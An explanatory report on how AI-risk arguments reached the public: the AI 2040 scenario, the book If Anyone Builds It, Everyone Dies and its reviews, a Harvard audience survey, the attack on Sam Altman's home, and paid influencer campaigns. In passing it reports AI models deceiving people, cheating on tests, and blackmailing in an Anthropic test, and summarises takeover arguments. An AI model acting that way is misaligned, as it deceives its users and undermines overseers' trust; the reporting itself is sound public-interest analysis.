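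In AI 2040, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI companies publish all their research, but not their model weights, so that governments and outside experts can see what they are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two governments also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which is modelled on nuclear deterrence but threatens AI chips instead of cities.

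AI 2040 is written as a story because its authors think most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. They call this test "scenario scrutiny". The test is useful, but it also counts against AI 2027's slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain uses its lead over China to stop and make its AI safe. In AI 2040, the authors say they don't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone if it has one.

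They also say AI 2027 "predicted" that the race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, though six months earlier they had complained about newspapers that made them sound too certain. The new title carries a similar risk, because 2040 is the date they would like, not their modal or median year. They thought companies would probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years.

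### How people received the sequel

Axios was the first to report on AI 2040, presenting it as a prescription from the people who had written the alarming forecast. The report mentioned that Vance had read AI 2027, then listed as obstacles a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China, and an administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo didn't dispute them, but said it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

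Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) launched the scenario with a blog post, *AI 2040*, which called it the least bad plan they knew of. One of the first readers to comment, Tóth Csaba, found the detail amazing but the politics incomplete. The story assumes that by 2028 American leaders will see AI and China as a single problem, whereas Tóth thought most politicians see them as separate. Tóth also asked why the government never takes over the AI companies. In the story, presidential candidates compete with increasingly dramatic ideas about AI, and nationalising unpopular companies would be more dramatic than most of these. The Defense Production Act might already allow it. The objection is strong because Tóth applies the scenario's own test and finds a likely step that was left out.

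Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, was more hostile. Plan A ends in late 2040 with people holding an "End Of The World Party" while they wait for superintelligence. Wennerberg asked how much this differs from the race ending, since both stories lead up to one final event. AI 2040 also describes a "Plan S", in which humanity shuts the technology down, but only in a few short paragraphs. Wennerberg suspected that its authors found the idea of ordinary life continuing a little disappointing.

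This is a fair comment on the storytelling, but it leaves out the purpose of the extra decade. In Plan A, people use that time to make AI safe, while in the race ending they take no time for that. Wennerberg also found it odd that people who expect a catastrophe would respond with charts and careful qualifications. That describes the November forecast well, but in his own post about it, Kokotajlo said how frightened he was.

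80,000 Hours gave the sequel a friendlier hearing. Rodriguez had Kokotajlo back on its podcast to discuss it.

AI 2040 appears to have reached far fewer people than AI 2027, which had almost a million visitors within weeks and inspired a film that passed 10 million views. No similar figures are known for the sequel. On the AI Futures Project's blog, the launch of AI 2040 got 200 likes, compared with 188 for the December 2025 forecasting model and 65 for the post correcting the newspapers. Likes mostly measure interest among people who already follow the group, so they are a poor guide to how many others read the scenario. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that September, but it is unclear whether the sequel contributed to his invitation.

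The authors' forecast soon conflicted with Plan A's timeline. In the story, the two governments make their deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would have arrived. By November 2026, the authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would make the deal about two years too late. Lifland and colleagues therefore called for the whole industry to pause first, with an international agreement to follow.

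## The book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its campaign

Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, five months after AI 2027 came out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote the book. It argues for halting the development of superintelligence everywhere, whereas AI 2027 tells a story with events set on specific dates. In its appeal for donations that December, MIRI (2025) quoted the book's central claim that everyone on Earth will die if any company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques".

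*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that engineers can neither choose a modern AI's goals precisely nor determine them afterwards, because they train it until it performs well instead of writing its behaviour line by line. The book calls such an AI "grown, not crafted". It argues that a superintelligence would be very good at getting whatever it wanted, that few of the things it might want would require keeping people alive, and that people could not win a fight against it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must agree not to let anyone build a superintelligence, and MIRI put a draft treaty on the book's website.

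The book contains an extinction story too, but only as an illustration. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, used a chess analogy in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* to explain why the story's details matter so little to Yudkowsky. Nobody can reliably predict the middle of a game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, but it is easy to predict that Stockfish will win. By this reasoning, AI 2027 tried to predict the course of events, which is much harder than predicting the outcome.

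A claim without dates can't slip by two years and draw embarrassing press coverage, but it also can't be graded the way Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025. The chess comparison also assumes part of what it is meant to show. People are sure that Stockfish will win because it has already beaten strong players many times, but nobody has seen a superintelligence compete against humanity.

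### Selling the book

MIRI worked on the book and its launch for about 18 months. In his LessWrong announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares said he hoped public figures would start talking about the danger, so that it would no longer feel like something to discuss "in hushed tones".

Bestseller lists count advance orders with first-week sales, so the campaign focused on getting people to buy early. *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a forum post by a supporter, argued for preordering to readers who already worried about AI. On publication day, MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) suggested buying a few copies as Christmas presents, and asked people to review the book on Amazon, make videos about it and start reading groups. MIRI offered to help with the groups and said it might supply the books. It had also hired a publicist.

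The campaign relied heavily on endorsements. MIRI collected them from an unusually wide range of people, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. A commenter on *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* thought the title made people check whether the authors were cranks, and that praise from well-known people who weren't was the quickest way to reassure them. Another commenter added that the same praise would have had less effect on a book with a timid title.

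Some endorsers recommended the book without agreeing that everyone would die. Yoshua Bengio called it a "thought-provoking scenario" that helped bring out critical risks. Joan Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Yale, thought it worthwhile for anyone who wanted to follow the debate about regulation. But Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on arms control at the White House, found the case for "global human annihilation" compelling. Two of the endorsers, Vitalik Buterin and Jaan Tallinn, have helped fund MIRI's work, Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's launch post identified them only as co-founders of Ethereum and Skype.

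Yudkowsky and Soares then gave interviews to CNN, ABC, NPR, CBS, Ezra Klein, Sam Harris, Hank Green and others, which MIRI said had drawn millions of views. Soares also appeared on Bannon's podcast. *The Atlantic* printed an edited excerpt from the second chapter.

*IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reports that the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic nonfiction, and eighth for hardcover nonfiction. A reader there asked what this implied, since the book had few Amazon reviews. A bestseller list ranks one week's sales, and a campaign built on advance orders concentrates sales in the first week. The ranking therefore shows that the campaign achieved its aim, but not how many people read the book, and MIRI has not published the number of copies sold.

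MIRI said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it brought in, without giving the sum. The organisation expected to spend about $7.1 million in total in 2025, and had around seven people working on communications, including the book's two authors.

In 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, hoping to raise $6 million by the end of the year. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, enough to secure a matching grant of $1.6 million. The book may have brought MIRI many new supporters, but according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the 195 new donors supplied only 38% of the money, while the 155 who had given before supplied the rest. An anonymous donor then offered $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than MIRI expected to spend in 2026.

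MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's effects confidently, though it reported that members of Congress, whom it didn't name, had said the book influenced their thinking. MIRI also planned to hire someone to measure which arguments and types of communication worked, which suggests that it didn't yet know.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, began by saying that when a book's main claim is that everyone will die horribly if the AI companies succeed, all that matters is whether the claim is correct. Other reviewers found it harder to separate the claim from the people making it.

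Yudkowsky and Soares write that people have often ignored catastrophic risks, such as leaded petrol and Chernobyl. In a *Guardian* review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shariatmadari (2025) replied that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, from Malthus's population crisis to the Y2K computer bug. The review also pointed out that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But Shariatmadari didn't think this settled anything, because someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

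At one extreme, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called the book the most important of the decade. At the other, the *New York Times* likened it to Scientology. Marcus, who had also criticized AI 2027, reviewed the book for the *Times Literary Supplement*. His advice was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss," and in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* he put the truth somewhere between the extremes.

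In his *Lawfare* review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) likewise treated the case as unproven. If the important questions are still open, they justify caution about building superintelligence, but not near certainty that it would kill everyone. This is a serious objection to the book, which claims such near certainty, but it would hardly weaken a book that argued only for caution.

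The most detailed attack was Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. She found the book more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". Her main complaint, quoted at length by a critic in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, was that they had not changed their minds when the technology changed. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined AI that people would write by hand, and he was sceptical of neural networks for years afterwards. He has admitted that this was a mistake. Today's AI systems are neural networks that learn from examples, yet Collier wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares "come to the exact same conclusions they always have". She also thought this way of building AI might make it safer, because today's most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking.

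Sabien replied in the same thread, speaking as an employee and not for the authors. He said MIRI's case depended on how powerful an AI was and how precisely anyone could set its goals, and that the choice of technology had never been essential to it. He argued that controlling a superintelligence would be hard even if its makers understood every part, and that growing one makes this harder because they don't understand all of its parts. He called Collier's point about human writing "badly, badly wrong" and referred readers to three chapters of the book's online supplement, which he said had already addressed it.

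Another commenter accused Sabien of defending an easier claim than the one in the book's title. The commenter found it plausible that a superintelligence would be hard to make safe, but not that it would kill everyone, since an AI might win a conflict and still offer people a deal, or might have no real goals and remain a tool. Sabien denied changing the subject and pointed out that AI systems now deceive people and cheat on tests, as MIRI had predicted. This is good evidence for the first part of MIRI's argument, that developers don't fully control what goals their models learn. The commenter was right about the second part, because the same behavior is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do to people.

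A last group of criticisms concerned style. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call and regretted that it was "such a chore to read". In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, who had helped write AI 2027, explained that the book was deliberately blunt. Moderates in AI safety think cautious language keeps academics, companies and governments willing to talk to them. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might rise up against AI if someone made the case plainly. Alexander noted that both camps say what they believe, and that each thinks its own message is also better public relations.

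### An hour at Harvard

Soares spoke at a public book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. He and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and chaired the event, surveyed the audience before and after it. They published the results as Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, audience members used their phones to estimate anonymously how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. They were asked to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares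 used the middle of each range to calculate averages.

About 180 people attended. The first survey was answered by 129 people and the second by 113. The researchers could match responses to both surveys for 89 people, whose mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine of them raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

The abstract instead gives the median, which rose from 50% to 70% and makes the shift look much larger. Because answers were grouped into ranges, the median can only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another, so a few people moving from "40–60%" to "60–80%" can shift it by 20 points. The mean better shows how much the audience as a whole moved.

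People who had known least about the subject moved most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing. All the groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates moved further.

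Of the ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up. Kestin and Soares suggested that experts might have been better able to engage with the objections. Kestin had asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, a point Collier also made. But two people are far too few to support any explanation.

The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their answers also rose, from 17% to 28%, and newcomers gained the most confidence. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs rather than become confused. That may be right, but people usually feel more confident after hearing a persuasive speaker, whether or not the speaker is correct. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to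 85%.

The people at the book talk had chosen to spend an evening hearing about the book, and those starting figures show how unusual they were. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, without telling them to assume that companies would be unimpeded, the median answer was 5%. A year later, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in another survey agreed with the statement about a global priority.

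Kestin and Soares also had no control group. Some people might have changed their answers because they had spent an hour thinking about the question, or because they knew what the speaker hoped to see. If Kestin and Soares had given the same two surveys to similar people who heard a different talk in between, they could have estimated how much of the change was due to Soares's case. They also can't separate the effect of his 13-minute presentation from that of the long conversation that followed, and they didn't survey anyone again a week or a month later. Controlled experiments on such messages avoid some of these problems.

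Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand, and the talk might have affected how expert they felt. The matched results also leave out about half of those present. If people who disliked the talk were less likely to fill in the second survey, the average change would look larger than it was.

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an obvious interest in finding that the talk worked. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the paper prominently reports that the experts moved in the other direction. Its limitations section discusses self-selection, social pressure and the missing respondents, but doesn't mention the lack of a control group or that Soares was both speaker and co-author.

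### The argument as a film

80,000 Hours released its video about the book in the same week as the Harvard talk. After two films that told stories, the makers wanted one that set out a whole argument. Messinger and Floyd wrote that the book had made this "really convenient", because Yudkowsky and Soares had already organized such an argument.

The video adapts the book's fictional scenario, explaining the argument along the way and working current research into the plot. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours because the team wanted to understand his whole outlook, not just hear him summarise the book. He also interviewed Bill Foster, a sitting member of Congress; Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI; and Dwarkesh Patel, who had questioned Kokotajlo at length the year before. The interviewees had a range of views on the book, and the makers said in the video where they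 themselves disagreed with it.

Early viewers on the forum where Messinger and Floyd announced the video praised its production, but some doubted that the argument came across. Jacob Peacock, who has worked on research about factory farming documentaries, thought it might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether anyone had tested it on one. Simon Newstead couldn't tell how Sable, the AI in the story, stopped its competitors or why it acted as it did. He acknowledged that the point might be that people wouldn't know Sable's motives, but thought the video should have said so.

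Newstead's confusion shows why it is difficult to combine an argument with a thriller. The book argues that AI is dangerous partly because its motives are hard to predict, but in a thriller a villain without a clear motive looks like a plot hole.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas later that morning at OpenAI's headquarters, where, prosecutors say, he had threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), a *Washington Post* report, described the federal complaint. It alleges that he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document that mentioned humanity's "impending extinction" and a plan to kill Altman, and appeared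 to name other AI executives.

He has pleaded not guilty to federal and state charges, including attempted murder. In July his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). There was also gunfire at Altman's home two days after the first attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* that the authorities linked only the Molotov cocktail to hatred of AI.

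Within hours of the attack, people began arguing about who had inspired it. Altman first thought of a critical *New Yorker* profile of him published that week. According to Mother Jones' *After the Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), he wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives" and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, blamed "doomers", a dismissive name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and called the attack "the logical outcome" of the book.

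Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) quoted more of the interview, in which Lehane criticised two extremes, one promising that everyone would paint watercolours in beachside homes, and the other made up of "doomers" with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". Newspapers reported that he had blamed the doomers for the attack, which he strongly implied but did not quite say in the quoted remarks.

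Some evidence suggests a connection. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that a Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about the book. He had also belonged to the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of his posts on the chat platform Discord and concluded that talk of existential risk had radicalised him over a long period.

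But the dates don't fit Krishnan's version well. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the suspect had joined its server about two years earlier, well over a year before the book came out. If fear of extinction did influence him, it probably didn't begin with the book.

The book's argument also gives no support to such an attack. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence, so harming one executive would not reduce the danger. They ask for an agreement between governments. Someone in a psychotic episode may not reason this way, and no court has yet established what he believed.

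Several journalists replied to Lehane that his industry had spread the same fears. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* recalled executives telling Congress how dangerous AI was while they sold it to the government, and called the warnings as much a sales tactic as a sincere prediction. This is a fair reply to Lehane, whose company can't easily object to the fear of extinction when Altman, its chief executive, signed the 2023 statement on it. But it doesn't answer the more general worry that frightening people about extinction, whoever does it, could lead a few of them to violence.

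Wright (2026) addressed that worry in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, arguing that writers aren't morally responsible for crimes they neither wanted nor encouraged, but that it is still reasonable to ask whether some kinds of speech make crimes more likely. He saw no reason for people speculating about causes to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight than the impression that rich people were preventing action on them. His example was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had given $50 million to a political fund that opposes AI regulation.

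Anger about AI has also led to threats that made no mention of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a new data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Researchers at Princeton counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres in a year.

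The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and Stop AI all condemned the attack. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, didn't think it was right to blame AI safety advocates. But he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and said that preventing this had to be "an active, ongoing effort".

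PauseAI gave the most detailed account of its contact with the suspect. He had posted 34 messages, attended no events and held no role. None openly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. After the attack, a moderator started deleting his messages, as the group usually did when it banned someone, but stopped when colleagues realised investigators might need them.

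PauseAI also argued that peaceful campaigns make violence less likely, because frightened people who have no lawful way to act may end up acting alone. This is plausible, but the suspect's case fits this argument poorly, because he had found a peaceful campaign two years earlier.

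## Paid online creators on both sides of the argument

Several groups that warn about AI now pay online creators with large audiences to discuss the danger. A political network backed by AI investors pays other creators to praise American AI and warn about China. Viewers often can't tell that the creators were paid, and the funders rarely publish their contracts, so most details come from journalists and watchdog groups.

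This was a change of strategy for the safety groups. Over the previous decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to the April 2026 *Washington Post* report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, described a "massive awareness gap with the public" and said people now get much of their information from online creators.

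### Grants, fellowships and sponsorships

The Future of Life Institute gives creators grants for projects they propose, such as a series of explainers, a daily TikTok account or a podcast. The terms on its *Digital Media Accelerator* page favour people who already have a following and would keep returning to AI safety. By April 2026 the programme had funded 30 projects in about a year and, according to its application form, planned to spend $100,000 a month.

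The institute requires creators to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", which could mean a spoken acknowledgement or a line in a description that few people open. The terms contain nothing about approving scripts, but the institute does steer the choice of subject. In September 2026 it began prioritizing content about losing control of advanced AI, harmful incidents, and the industry's "race-to-replace".

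*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile Dossier article about the journalism grantmaker Tarbell, argued that funders who can choose whom to pay don't need to edit the work. The same is true of grants for videos. Still, a creator who proposes an idea and writes the script has much more freedom than one who receives a finished script.

The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about books. It required 60% of what they posted in that time to be about AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as extinction. Fellows were not required to express a particular opinion. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, mostly discusses AI and work, for a TikTok audience that is about 70% women.

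ControlAI sponsors videos on other people's channels. When the *Post* reported on it, the 2025 and 2026 videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration had 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the popular science series *SciShow* had 1.8 million. Sponsorship reached far more people, but the *Post* didn't report what ControlAI paid for either video or how much control it had over the scripts.

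On its *Superintelligent AI* page, ControlAI demands a ban on superintelligence, but some videos that safety groups support only explain how quickly AI is improving or describe existing systems behaving unexpectedly.

The Future of Life Institute has also spent $8 million on advertising in important American states, according to Huxiu. The advertisements use a mother's account of her child's suicide to argue for regulation. On its recruitment page, a related campaign called Protect What's Human asks for builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. Huxiu complains that such campaigns make a planned message look like the spontaneous view of ordinary people. This can mislead viewers even when every speaker is sincere, because viewers don't know how the organisers chose the speakers.

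Creators also have to attract viewers, whoever pays them. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, told an audience at a Frame event in Berkeley that his video about Anthropic's research on blackmail by AI models had flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views.

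Spartz's title had some basis in the research, but it made an artificial test sound like a crime. Huxiu pointed out that the widely quoted 96% blackmail rate came from a test in which researchers had deliberately removed every acceptable alternative, and that nobody had seen the behaviour in real use. These conditions are too long to fit in a title. Spartz has since moved from industry news towards stories about how AI might take over, which he said evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

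### What a viewer minute costs

In September 2025 Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch tried to work out which channels gave donors the most for their money. Chen works at Manifund, a funding platform that had supported AI safety videos and was considering supporting more, and Abramovitch recommends grants there. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, started from the viewer minute, one minute of one person's watching time, and adjusted it for quality:

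Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They then divided the result by the cost of the videos, including the value of the creators' time and subtracting any revenue. The three weights are matters of judgement.

| Weight | Meaning | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Qa, audience | How much the average viewer matters, with a random person counting as 1 | 0.1 to 100 |
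| Qf, fidelity | How valuable a minute is, with an average Robert Miles video counting as 1 | 0.01 to 10 |
| Qm, message | How close the message is to what the person making the estimate wants viewers to hear | −1 to 1 |

Robert Miles has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Abramovitch found about $300,000 in grants to him over three years and estimated a total cost of $1 million, assuming the same rate throughout. He estimated 31.6 million viewer minutes from the views and lengths of Miles's videos, guessing that people watched about a third of each one. That is 31.6 viewer minutes per dollar before any weighting.

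Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, partly because a few people had told him that the videos helped lead them to work in AI safety. The fidelity weight is 1 by definition. For someone who fully agrees with Miles's message, the result is 31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1, or about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. With the weight of 4 that Abramovitch gave the audience of the animation channel Rational Animations, the result would be about 126.

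By this measure, good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, and Chen and Abramovitch compared this with the price of advertising. Promoting a video on YouTube costs about 3 cents for 15 seconds of viewing, which buys about 8 viewer minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement cost about $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which also comes to about 8 minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global income to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.

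Most of that gap comes from the weights. Miles's unweighted figure is only about four times that of YouTube advertising, and giving the Super Bowl audience a weight of 3 would raise that advertisement's figure to about 24. The advertising figures also leave out the cost of making the advertisements. Some videos easily beat advertising without weighting, including the AI 2027 film, which cost 11 cents per hour of viewing, or more than 500 viewer minutes per dollar.

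Creators soon found mistakes in the data. One who makes short videos said the estimate had counted $24,000 of funding when he had used $8,000, and had greatly undercounted how long people had watched his videos. Correcting both raised his score from 18 to 389. The funding correction alone would triple the score, so viewing time must have been undercounted by a factor of about seven.

He also pointed out that the 17 million views listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast belonged to its whole channel, which includes popular films about killer robots and nuclear war. The podcast had about 1 million. He thought the assumption that people watch 33% of a video was far too high for podcasts, since viewers watched an average of 12% of his most popular ones. Some podcasts had also bought advertising to increase their views. Rational Animations reported spending about $4.4 million, compared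 with an estimate of roughly $3.5 million.

The same creator objected to the weights. Abramovitch had valued the content of the podcast *Cognitive Revolution* at 12 times the creator's, although both had published the same interview. The creator said he had warned Abramovitch about missing data and offered to help before publication, but that Abramovitch had refused. Chen and Abramovitch published their spreadsheet so that others could change it, and wrote that their results shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. That caveat was sensible, because the ranking is not yet a good guide for donors if one channel can improve more than twentyfold after a comment.

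Even perfect data wouldn't show whether the videos persuaded anyone. A minute counts equally whether the viewer already agrees, changes their mind or watches in disbelief. A devoted fan's hundredth minute probably has less effect than a newcomer's first, but the formula adds them together. A more alarming title can increase watching time without making a video more convincing or accurate. The fidelity weight is meant to correct for this, but it is only somebody's opinion of the video, and nobody surveyed the viewers.

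Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel, made a video to get viewers to email their representatives through ControlAI's website. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but apparently produced far fewer emails. The second video would look much better if judged by watching time. Emails don't prove that a video persuaded anyone either, since many of the senders may already have agreed, but they are closer than watching time to what ControlAI was trying to achieve.

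### Build American AI

The campaign on the industry's side became public after an agency offered work to Taylor Lorenz, a reporter who covers influencers and politics. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the agency asked her to spread a message about the dangers of Chinese AI, and she wrote about the campaign in *WIRED* in May 2026. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, was behind the offer. A super PAC is an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with candidates.

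*OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a fund that opposes tougher AI laws. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By 2026 it had raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments, according to *The Influence Machine*, an anonymous newsletter article. Leading the Future has to disclose its donors, but Build American AI does not have to.

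Build American AI hired the marketing agency SM4, which approached the creators. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes two phases. In the first, creators posted about family routines or productivity and spoke well of American AI. Some labelled the posts as advertisements, but didn't always make clear who had paid. In the second, the agency offered about $5,000 for each TikTok video warning that China's progress in AI could threaten Americans' jobs, data and security.

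The agency supplied sample scripts and suggested that creators deliver the message while cooking or looking after children. One script ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" The campaign sought creators with "left-of-center" audiences, according to a press release from Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against big technology companies (*OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad Campaign*, 2026). Some creators declined because they disliked the emphasis on China or didn't want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

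Supporters of the American industry say competition with China is real, and AI 2027 also assumes this. The more serious problem with the campaign is that viewers couldn't take the source into account. Someone watching a parent talk in a kitchen didn't know that AI investors had paid for the warning about China, so they had no reason to ask whether it was also an argument against regulating those investors' companies.

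China's state-run People's Daily Online retold Lorenz's story about the campaign in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), presenting it as evidence that America exaggerates the threat from Chinese AI.

OpenAI told *WIRED* that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and hadn't given either group money or other support. It says Brockman donated in a personal capacity. *Obsolete*'s writer, a critic of the company, was skeptical of this distinction. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had helped set up the super PAC, though he said he no longer helped run it. Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, had also referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, which OpenAI denied. This doesn't prove that OpenAI paid for the videos, but it explains why people in Washington treat the fund as representing the company.

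Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, and Lorenz later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that pretended to be on opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb", and the other, "John Doomer", posed as an opponent of AI and used violent imagery. Two weeks before the attack on Sam Altman's home, "John Doomer" responded to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. If the connection is right, Build American AI was linked to an account that produced the kind of rhetoric that people allied with the group blamed for the attack.

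Johnston also found that Build American AI had paid a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the service without the group's knowledge, and that the group had dropped the vendor.

Neither side is fully open about its political money. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes a Campaign Legal Center complaint to the Federal Election Commission, which alleges that two super PACs financed largely by Leading the Future hid who received more than 90% of their spending. On the other side, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety laws, doesn't name all its donors. Its main known funder is Anthropic, which gave $20 million, according to *The Influence Machine*.

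### More than 80 accounts on X

On 16 November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported a larger but less certain case. It concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" been paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Model Republic's publisher, The Midas Project, is an advocacy group with a side in the dispute, but the investigation's data is available for others to explore.

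Its author, Philip Dowdell, followed the links in the posts. The shortened links usually passed through mycreator.studio, which recorded the creator and the campaign, before reaching the article. Some of the final addresses included "urban_legend" as the source of the click. Urban Legend is a marketing company that pays influencers, and links from another of its known addresses had passed through mycreator.studio as early as 2021. Dowdell found over 8,000 posts with such links, most unrelated to AI, and at least two dozen campaigns about AI.

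That is strong evidence that Urban Legend organised the campaigns. The evidence of payment is less direct. In an archived copy of its terms from December 2023, the company promises creators fees for "conversions", such as clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links also invited followers to become paid influencers through Urban Legend. Dowdell reasonably inferred that the others had similar deals, but he didn't have payment records for individual posts. Urban Legend declined to comment.

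It is even less clear who hired Urban Legend. One post labelled itself an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Several campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's AI adviser. Others supported the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. The investigation doesn't show that Nvidia paid, and companies can benefit from an article without paying anyone to share it.

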